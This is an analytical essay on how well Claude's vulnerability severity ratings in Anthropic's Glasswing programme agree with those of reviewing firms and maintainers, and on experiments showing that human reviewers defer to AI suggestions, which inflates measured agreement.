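Better findings can't be the only reason for the latest rise. Between August and November, confirmed findings grew by 1,433, while reviewed findings grew by only 1,368. Even if the firms confirmed every new finding, they must also have confirmed at least 65 of August's unconfirmed ones, or Anthropic must have dropped those from the count. Some may have been awaiting a verdict in August. Anthropic's notes on the November update explain why three other totals fell, but not this change.

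In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who tracks the programme for the security data company VulnCheck, questioned the true positive rate for a different reason. The August ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence of false positives because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the finding's details creates a new one, a duplicate report can describe a real flaw, and the number of fixes depends heavily on how quickly maintainers work.

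### Severity ratings in April and May

Anthropic published its first comparison of severity ratings in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues reported that outside reviewers gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. They wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

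Anthropic sent its reviewers the most severe findings, and a sample chosen that way can mislead whatever its size. Tom's Hardware criticised Anthropic for extrapolating from just 198 reviews, but the number of reviews is a smaller problem. If the 198 reports had been a random sample, the agreement rate for all findings would probably lie between 84% and 93%.

The results Anthropic published on 22 May were much less favourable. Of the 1,587 real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,094 (69%) as high or critical. If reviewers rated the other 493 medium or low, they agreed exactly with Claude on at most 69% of these flaws, and on fewer if they moved any between high and critical.

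Anthropic extrapolated again, this time from the May results, and estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 candidates Claude had rated high or critical would keep such a rating after review. This is more cautious than counting all 6,202, but it still assumes that the findings people had reviewed were typical of the rest.

### The November table

The November dashboard compares Claude's initial ratings with those of the firms:

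| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Claude and the firm chose the same band for 1,643 findings, or 88.0%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because both used "high" for most findings. Claude used it 60.4% of the time and the firms 65.4%, so if their ratings were unrelated, both would choose "high" for about 39.5% of findings. Adding the other three bands brings chance agreement to about 46%. Kappa is therefore (0.880 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458), or about 0.78, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial". Claude and the firms rated these particular findings similarly, and their frequent use of "high" doesn't explain the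 agreement.

Anthropic also reports that 97.9% of the ratings were within one band of each other. This is very weak evidence of reliability, because rating every finding "high" without reading it would have come within one band of the firm's rating 97.1% of the time. The exact agreement rate is more informative, since the same approach would have matched the firm's rating only 65% of the time.

With quadratic weights, kappa falls to about 0.73. Weighting often raises kappa when most disagreements are small, but here a few extreme ones lower it. On 17 findings, Claude and the firm split between "critical" and "low", with Claude giving the higher rating on 14. These 17 make up less than 1% of the findings in the table but account for 36% of the weighted disagreement. Without them, the weighted kappa would be 0.82. Such a wide gap suggests that Claude and the firm assumed different facts about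 the software, so these would be good cases for Anthropic to publish in detail.

The firms agreed with only 56% of Claude's "critical" ratings, compared with 96% of its "high" ratings, 91% of its "medium" ratings and 79% of its "low" ratings. They lowered most of the other "critical" ratings to "high". Claude gave a "critical" rating to 170 of the 189 findings that the firms considered critical, so its main fault, by the firms' standards, was using that rating too often. Across the whole table, Claude's rating was higher than the firm's in 169 of the 225 disagreements.

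### Why the May and November results differ

In the November table, Claude had rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms gave 1,373 of them (96%) one of those two ratings as well. In May, the figure was 69% of the real findings.

The table may leave out many of the disagreements. It covers only firm-reviewed findings in the disclosure ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting high and critical flaws. A finding that both Claude and the firm rate high is therefore more likely to enter the ledger than one the firm lowers to medium.

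Suppose Claude rates 100 real flaws as high severity, and a firm agrees on 69 and lowers 31 to medium. Anthropic then reports 65 of the 69 and three of the 31. A table of only the reported flaws would show that the firm confirmed 65 of Claude's 68 high ratings, or 96%, although it confirmed 69% of the original 100.

The published totals support this hypothesis. The November table covers findings discovered since November 2025, so it could have included all 493 of the May findings that were real but not confirmed as high or critical. Yet even after five more months of reviews, it contains only 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and a firm rated lower. At least 436 of the May findings must therefore be missing from the table, unless Anthropic or the firms later changed their ratings. Some may never have received a severity rating from a firm, for instance because the flaw was already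 known. In that case, the firms' rate of agreement with Claude in May would be higher than 69%.

But a preference for severe findings doesn't easily explain the rest of the table. If Anthropic had mostly left out flaws the firms rated medium, it should also have left out most of those Claude rated medium, but the table has 367 flaws that both rated medium. The firms may have reviewed many such flaws after May, or some maintainers may have wanted to receive them.

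Another hypothesis is that the ratings became more consistent. The May totals covered only findings by Mythos Preview, but the November totals include findings by other Claude models. The review procedure may have changed too. In May, Anthropic said it triaged some findings itself, but in its November description it mentioned only the firms. Either change could have raised agreement on newer findings, but neither explains why so many of the older disagreements are missing.

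Both hypotheses could be partly right. Anthropic could test them by publishing the same table for all 6,376 reviewed findings, split by model and date of review.

### How maintainers rated the flaws

Maintainers agreed with Claude much less often than the firms did. Shortly after the late-August update, Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for the findings in the ledger that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Claude rated at least 40% of these findings high or critical when the maintainer didn't, so the two can't have agreed exactly on more than 60%.

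VulnCheck sells data for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other ratings are unreliable. Garrity doesn't say how many findings were compared, and they aren't a random sample. A maintainer's rating typically comes from a published security advisory, so flaws without an advisory are mostly missing from the comparison. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings in the comparison high or critical, compared with 77% of those in the November table.

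A smaller comparison by Echo, reported by Help Net Security, had a similar result. Echo compared Claude's severity ratings for 27 flaws with CVE identifiers against those of maintainers and independent CVSS assessors. Thirteen ratings matched, 13 of Claude's were higher and one was lower. Only one of Claude's eight "critical" ratings matched. The published totals for each severity band imply a kappa of about 0.16, although 27 flaws are too few for a precise estimate.

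One of the 27 was in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows. Claude rated it critical because an attacker could interfere with workflows in other parts of the system. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential and know about the targeted workflows.

Anthropic explains such differences by saying that maintainers often apply project-specific severity rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. This is plausible and fits the Temporal and MinIO cases reasonably well. But Anthropic also says that the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take this context into account. In the November table, the firms rated 75.5% of the findings high or critical, barely below Claude's 76.6%. If the firms knew most of what the maintainers know, their ratings should be closer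 to the maintainers' than they are. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but Anthropic could make a better one by comparing the firms' and maintainers' ratings of the same flaws.

Different scoring methods may also contribute to disagreements over severity, since the assessors may not all have used CVSS. The ledger gives each assessor's severity band but not the CVSS metrics behind it, as Garrity (2026) complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. With those metrics, a reader could see whether Claude and a maintainer disagreed about the access an attacker needs or the damage an attack would do.

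Maintainers may also play down flaws in their own software, but this is doubtful as a general explanation, because Zhang, Massacci and Zhang found that vendors tended to score flaws higher than the NVD did.

A new policy will give maintainers more reason to choose a lower severity rating. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix a high or critical flaw before Anthropic discloses it, and 45 days to fix any other flaw. The current limit is 90 days for all flaws.

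Claude and the firms put a flaw on different sides of that line for only 5% of the findings in the November table, but Claude and the maintainers did so for at least 40% of the findings in Garrity's comparison. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the ratings differ, so a maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium will usually gain 15 days. If maintainers start lowering ratings to gain that time, their ratings will become a worse standard for checking Claude's.

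### How curl's developers judged AI reports

Curl's security team accepted one of the five vulnerabilities that the AI labeled "confirmed". Stenberg never got direct access to the model, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results.

According to a methodology note quoted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the AI verified every candidate against the source code before reporting its findings. This check could show that the code behaved as described, but not whether curl's developers considered that behaviour a vulnerability.

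The AI did better at finding ordinary bugs. Its report described about 20, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model therefore seems to have been good at spotting faults in curl but much worse at deciding which were vulnerabilities. But five findings are too few to estimate how often it is wrong. If they were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

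The curl case isn't a good test of Anthropic's true positive rate, although Garrity cited it as a reason to doubt that rate. The firms count as real some flaws that a project's own team would not accept as vulnerabilities. curl is also unusually well tested, so the easiest flaws to find had probably been fixed already.

Curl's developers had already removed many of them with the help of other AI tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, they had made between 200 and 300 fixes prompted mainly by AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Stenberg estimated that these tools had also found a dozen or more vulnerabilities that received CVE identifiers, or roughly one for every 20 fixes. These figures show what the tools contributed, but calculating a true positive rate would also require the number of reports that curl rejected.

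Reports from large companies have the same gap. According to Anthropic's May update, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, including 400 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered Mythos Preview's false positive rate better than human testers', but the update gives neither rate.

Real bugs can also take more of a project's time than they are worth. Stenberg described the real problems in the later batch of 45 reports as more theoretical than the bugs that users report. Users usually report something that went wrong for them, whereas an AI often finds a problem that no user has run into. Eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting for attention when Stenberg wrote about them. Because the flaws were so trivial, Stenberg thought it reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part.

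### What outsiders can verify

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details behind them. Anthropic has since published more, including the severity table, but outsiders can still check only part of the record.

For each entry in the ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Changing the details would change the code, so once Anthropic releases them, anyone can check that they are the ones it used. The details include Claude's and the firm's severity ratings as they stood when Anthropic computed the hash. However, nobody can tell from the hashes how Anthropic chose which findings to put in the ledger.

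Some of the totals also don't match. Garrity noticed in the August figures that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. By November the counts were 629 and 217, and Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain the gap.

Neither Anthropic's glossary nor its other documents establish whether the firms rate severity without seeing Claude's rating first. The May update describes reviewers as "re-assessing" each finding's severity, which suggests that they knew Claude's rating but doesn't prove it. The November dashboard, the disclosure policy and the 16 November announcement don't address the question. The hashes can preserve both ratings, but they can't show what the reviewer saw before choosing one. If the firms saw Claude's rating first, some of the 88% agreement may reflect deference to it.

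## Experiments on reviewers who see the AI's answer first

In experiments, people who see an AI's answer before giving their own usually move towards it, even when researchers have deliberately made it wrong. How far they move depends on the task and their experience. Some of this movement is sensible, because an AI that is usually right is worth listening to, but all of it raises the rate at which people agree with the AI.

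### From a rigged wheel to an AI's rating

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, described in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

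The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so nobody had a reason to use its number. As Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), any trace of an irrelevant anchor in an answer means the person adjusted too little. An AI's rating, by contrast, carries information.

Suppose a reviewer rates flaws as serious or minor and is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is right and the reviewer wrong on 27% of flaws (0.9 × 0.3), while the reviewer is right and the AI wrong on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). When they disagree, the AI is right about four times out of five, so a reviewer with no special reason to doubt its rating should switch to it. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the reviewer would do better to ignore it.

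A reviewer who always switches to the better AI's rating makes fewer mistakes but no longer checks the AI's work. The two would agree on 66% of flaws if the reviewer couldn't see the AI's ratings. They agree on 100% when the reviewer always switches, even though the AI is right on only 90%.

### Anchoring or sensible use of advice?

Researchers disagree about when to call this kind of deference a bias. In *Deciding fast and slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues treated an AI's prediction as an anchor and tested whether giving people more time would weaken its influence. According to Collins's account, they asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model. The workers first practised on 15 students. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure.

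On the 36 test cases, the model was right 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. Those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence that more time reduces anchoring. Collins notes that the effect was barely significant and that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

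A second experiment included a group that worked without the model. These workers did better than the assisted groups when the model was wrong and worse when it was right. The groups were about equally accurate overall, because the model was roughly as good as an unaided worker.

Rastogi and colleagues concluded that anchoring harmed the assisted workers on the cases the model got wrong. Collins objects that the workers could have avoided this harm only by ignoring the model completely, which would have been unreasonable after the researchers vouched for it. Collins prefers to call the model's prediction a prior, a starting belief that people weigh against other evidence. On this view, the workers used the information they had, which was false.

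Collins is right about these workers. Anyone who relies on imperfect advice will sometimes make mistakes by following it, so a few such mistakes don't prove bias. Reviewers are biased if they could tell when the AI is wrong but follow it just as readily then, or if they follow it more than its record warrants. Sensible deference raises the agreement rate just as bias does, so anyone reading that rate has to worry about both.

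### Teachers and a wrong grade

An experiment with teachers in Greece is much closer to the wheel experiment, because the suggested grade gave them no information they couldn't work out themselves. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's five answers to an exercise in their subject. A list marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could find the fair grade by counting.

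Every teacher also saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the work deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a human colleague or an AI grading system, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from the fair grade, AI's suggestion |
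|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues measured how far the final grades were from the fair ones, not how many teachers corrected the error. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away from the fair grade. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair grade, the averages would mean that 46% kept the harsh grade when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI. For the lenient grade, the figures would be 64% and 60%. Many teachers may have chosen a grade in between, but on average they left around half of an easily visible error uncorrected.

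The AI label made this somewhat worse for harsh grades. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated that the label added 0.30 points to the distance, or 22%, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by less, about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. In a combined analysis, the label did have a larger effect when the grade was harsh.

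Goulas and colleagues write that teachers generally overrode the AI's lenient grades and returned to the fair grade. That is hard to reconcile with an average distance of 1.8 points from the fair grade, which is larger than for the harsh grades. Some of this distance may come from generosity, because some teachers would give a weak student more than a 2 even without a suggestion. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't separate generosity from anchoring. But generosity is a poor explanation for giving good work less than an 8.

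The teachers followed the AI even though they rated its ability below that of the human colleague and were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The researchers suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers answered the competence questions after grading and still rated the AI below the colleague when both were harsh.

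### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists can check an AI's suggestion against the image, but many still follow a wrong one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

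| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Based on the table, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and very experienced ones about 71%. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the average inexperienced radiologist and roughly the same as the average very experienced one.

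According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median of 9 out of 10 and their own rating skills a 2. Collins's argument applies well to them, because people who think they are bad at a task and have just seen ten good suggestions have reason to accept the eleventh. The very experienced radiologists have less of an excuse, but they also got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

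However, the drop in accuracy is the difference between accuracy with right suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones, so it includes the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

A reader may also make the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested radiology residents, counts a response as automation bias when it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. The total therefore includes any residents who would have chosen the same wrong answer on their own.

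Unaided readings of the same images help solve both problems. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

| Readers' experience | Rated these scans unremarkable without AI | Rated these scans unremarkable with AI |
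|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The AI's false alarms clearly swayed the inexperienced readers, while the very experienced readers called as many scans unremarkable as before. This is more encouraging than the mammography result, but 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on experts.

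*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons residents gave for changing their BI-RADS ratings of mammograms after seeing the AI's answer. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had missed, and a similar number said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. An agreement rate counts all agreement equally, even though agreement after a second look at the image is better evidence for the AI's answer than agreement out of trust.

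### Physicians using language models

Physicians who use a chatbot get a written argument along with its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when that argument is wrong. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

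| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points and the share of correct first choices by 18.3 points.

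These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group had unaltered advice. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the first group did, their first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The averages also include physicians who didn't look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

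The comparison is between good and flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Other research suggests this can happen. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice helped a great deal.

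Experienced reviewers benefit less from AI advice and are also harmed less by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better after seeing a language model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists did not improve. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's responses were biased. The people who gain most from seeing an AI's answer therefore seem least able to tell when it is wrong, which makes them poor validators.

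### Checking values from emissions reports

The largest of these experiments closely resembles routine validation. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a sentence giving the company's emissions for a certain year "according to the AI", and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Experts had established the right answers beforehand.

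The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, and they randomly varied three things:

- whether participants who rejected a figure also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would get a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task

They then measured accuracy on the other seven tables, of which four had wrong figures and three had correct ones.

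Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct figures. As a result, their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though a fuller statistical model found no difference. Beck and colleagues describe the lower number of rejections as people saving effort. Some participants may also have suspected an error, looked for a better figure, failed to find one and realised the AI was right.

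The other two factors made little difference. Participants who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching later errors than those who had seen three correct ones. This may be partly because nobody told them which figures were wrong. The bonus didn't improve accuracy either, though it was small and few could expect to win it.

Participants' accuracy of 66% to 68% was only 9 to 11 percentage points above the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all seven figures. Accepting them all would have given 43%. How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules for what to count, even though the rules were on the screen. On one table, the AI's figure was correct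 but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also tended to trust AI more in healthcare. They answered questions about the advice at the end, so their behaviour could have shaped some of their views. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying participants before the task.

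The sceptics' advantage may not carry over to a more reliable AI, because four of the seven figures in this test were wrong. For example, a sceptic might catch 75% of errors and reject 35% of correct figures, while a more trusting person catches 60% and rejects 20%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic would be right 71% of the time and the trusting person 69%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic would be right 66% of the time and the trusting person 78%.

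These results also don't contradict those from the Greek teachers, because Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes, while Goulas and colleagues compared teachers who saw different labels. A group can distrust AI on average and still defer to it, while its most sceptical members defer least. In the teacher experiment, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and others were uncertain.

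Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so they couldn't measure how much the figures changed people's answers. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that included such a group. Participants choosing between job applicants showed little bias without AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them in about 90% of their choices.

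### Labels that flatter the AI

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how deference distorts an AI's measured performance. Online workers labelled 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

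| | Labels by unaided people | Labels by people who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4 when three of five people had to agree | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with GPT-4 when all five had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against these labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and extra labels, rose by 0.32 only because the people had seen those labels before choosing their own. For health education and support, one of GPT-4's weakest labels, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

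The annotators weren't obviously careless. They spent at least as much time as the unaided group and failed simple comprehension questions no more often. They also reported more confidence. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how useful they found them.

Using AI-assisted labels can also change a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which people said they had based vaccine decisions on data, which made this the rarest motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which would have made it one of the more common motives.

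Some of the assisted labels may have been better than the unaided ones. With 20 labels to choose from, people will overlook some that fit, and a suggestion can remind them of those. These labels have no objective standard, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.32 came from useful reminders and how much from undue influence. But an evaluator who saw only the 0.79 wouldn't know that unaided people disagreed with the model so often.

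Checking whether the annotators agree wouldn't reveal the problem. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing everyone the same suggestions also raises agreement, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels. A majority vote among five people who have all seen the same answer therefore removes much less error than a vote among independent raters.

The team used crowdworkers and a deliberately subjective task, and acknowledged that specialists might resist the suggestions better. The radiology results suggest that some specialists would resist them better, though not completely.

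### When experts follow the AI too little

Some experiments have found that reviewers give the AI's answer too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average for this reason. Their performance did improve when they were given information about the patient that the AI lacked.

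Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the image, and a radiologist and an AI each put it at 70% after looking at the same image. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be 84%. If both relied on the same shadow, it would still be 70%. A security expert who reads an AI's report and finds it convincing could make the same mistake by treating their own reaction as a second piece of evidence.

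Physicians have also gained little from language models that outperformed them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with access to a language model with physicians using only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, and the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

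Collins thinks this is the more common problem. Collins cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. Collins also reanalysed an earlier forecasting experiment and found that one group of participants who could overrule an algorithm made its forecasts worse. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, which Medical Economics covered in August 2026, suggests that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it also beats the two working together.

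When people can't tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice, they can follow it too little overall and still follow its mistakes too often. In Collins's reading of the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, whatever made workers reject more wrong predictions also made them reject more correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would lower the agreement rate without necessarily making it a better guide to the AI's accuracy.

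The physicians studied by Goh and colleagues also had a different task from validators. They had to diagnose a patient and could use the model as they liked, whereas a validator starts with a specific answer and has to confirm or change it, as in the experiments by Beck, Schroeder, Dratsch and their colleagues.

### What carries over to vulnerability severity

None of these experiments tested how security experts rate a flaw's severity after seeing an AI's rating. The results probably apply better to severity ratings than to judgments of whether a flaw exists, because a crash can confirm a flaw but doesn't show how to apply the severity rules. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues were worst at catching misapplied rules.

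Experts also disagree so much about severity that a competent colleague could often have given the same rating as the AI. A reviewer may therefore see no strong reason to overrule it. If the firm expects reviewers to justify changing a rating but not confirming one, the extra work may discourage them further.

Professional reviewers have some protection against being swayed by the AI's answer that crowdworkers lack, because they can try an attack themselves. Experience helped the radiologists, but it may help security reviewers less, because years of using CVSS made little difference to how well people's ratings matched the official guidance. The firms that check Claude's findings changed 44% of its "critical" ratings in the November table, so they don't simply copy its ratings.

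The size of the effect is harder to generalize than its direction. Researchers chose which errors to plant, and they made the AI wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases, half of the physicians' cases and four of the seven scored emissions tables. Nobody knows how often an AI's severity ratings for security flaws are wrong, or how often reviewers would have chosen a different rating without seeing the AI's. To estimate the effect, a security firm would have to hide the AI's rating from its reviewers for a random share of the flaws.

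## How the design of a check changes what its agreement rate means

Reviewers may agree with an AI because it is accurate or because they copied its ratings. Suppose a reviewer copies a share d of the AI's ratings and judges the rest independently, matching the AI on a share q of those. The agreement rate is then:

observed agreement = d + (1 − d)q

| Share copied (d) | Agreement on the rest (q) | Observed agreement |
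|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 40% | 80% | 88% |
| 70% | 60% | 88% |

All three reviewers would report 88% agreement, the rate in Anthropic's November table. These are illustrations, not estimates for Anthropic's programme or any other. If the reviewer in the last row judged every flaw independently, they would disagree with the AI on 40% of them, but readers couldn't tell this from the agreement rate.

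An evaluator who knows q can calculate d. Suppose a security firm hides the AI's rating for a random share of flaws. Its reviewers match the AI on 70% of the flaws with hidden ratings, which is q, and on 88% of the flaws with visible ratings. Then d is (0.88 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 60%. This figure measures the AI's influence on the reviewers. It doesn't measure their carelessness, because some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

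Copying the AI's ratings also weakens oversight. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 ratings are wrong, and an independent reviewer would catch 14 of them and dispute none of the correct ones. The agreement rate would be 86%. If the reviewer instead copies 70% of the ratings, right and wrong alike, they catch only about four of the 20 errors, and the agreement rate rises to about 96% even though the AI is no more accurate. The reviewer now misses about 16 errors instead of six. They would miss fewer if they copied mainly on easy cases, where the AI is usually right.

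### When the AI's answer shapes the reference standard

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call a closely related problem incorporation bias, which occurs when a test's own result helps to form the reference standard it is judged against. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study that tested whether X-rays and CT scans can reveal a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the doctors' decision to operate on the shunt. Doctors often use scans when making this decision, so the scans could look accurate partly because the doctors had believed them. An evaluator makes the same mistake by scoring an AI against reviewers who saw its ratings before giving their own.

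Hiding the AI's rating prevents this, but the reviewer and the AI can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI had analysed. Dental X-rays miss many cases, so the person and the AI can easily agree that a diseased tooth is healthy. The paper found no sign that any of the readers had used the AI's output, so blinding them would not have helped.

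They also compare two evaluations of one commercial product family. In one, the product found 92.3% of the lesions that people had seen on the same X-rays, while in the other it found 47.9% of the lesions that two specialists had found on three-dimensional scans. The evaluations used different patients and very different numbers of X-rays (20 and 334), so the difference in reference standards may explain only part of the gap.

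The same applies to software flaws. A reviewer who can't see that the AI rated a flaw "critical" may still rely on its description of the attack for the facts. To avoid repeating the AI's mistakes, the reviewer has to get some facts elsewhere, for example by attempting the attack or asking the maintainer how people install the software.

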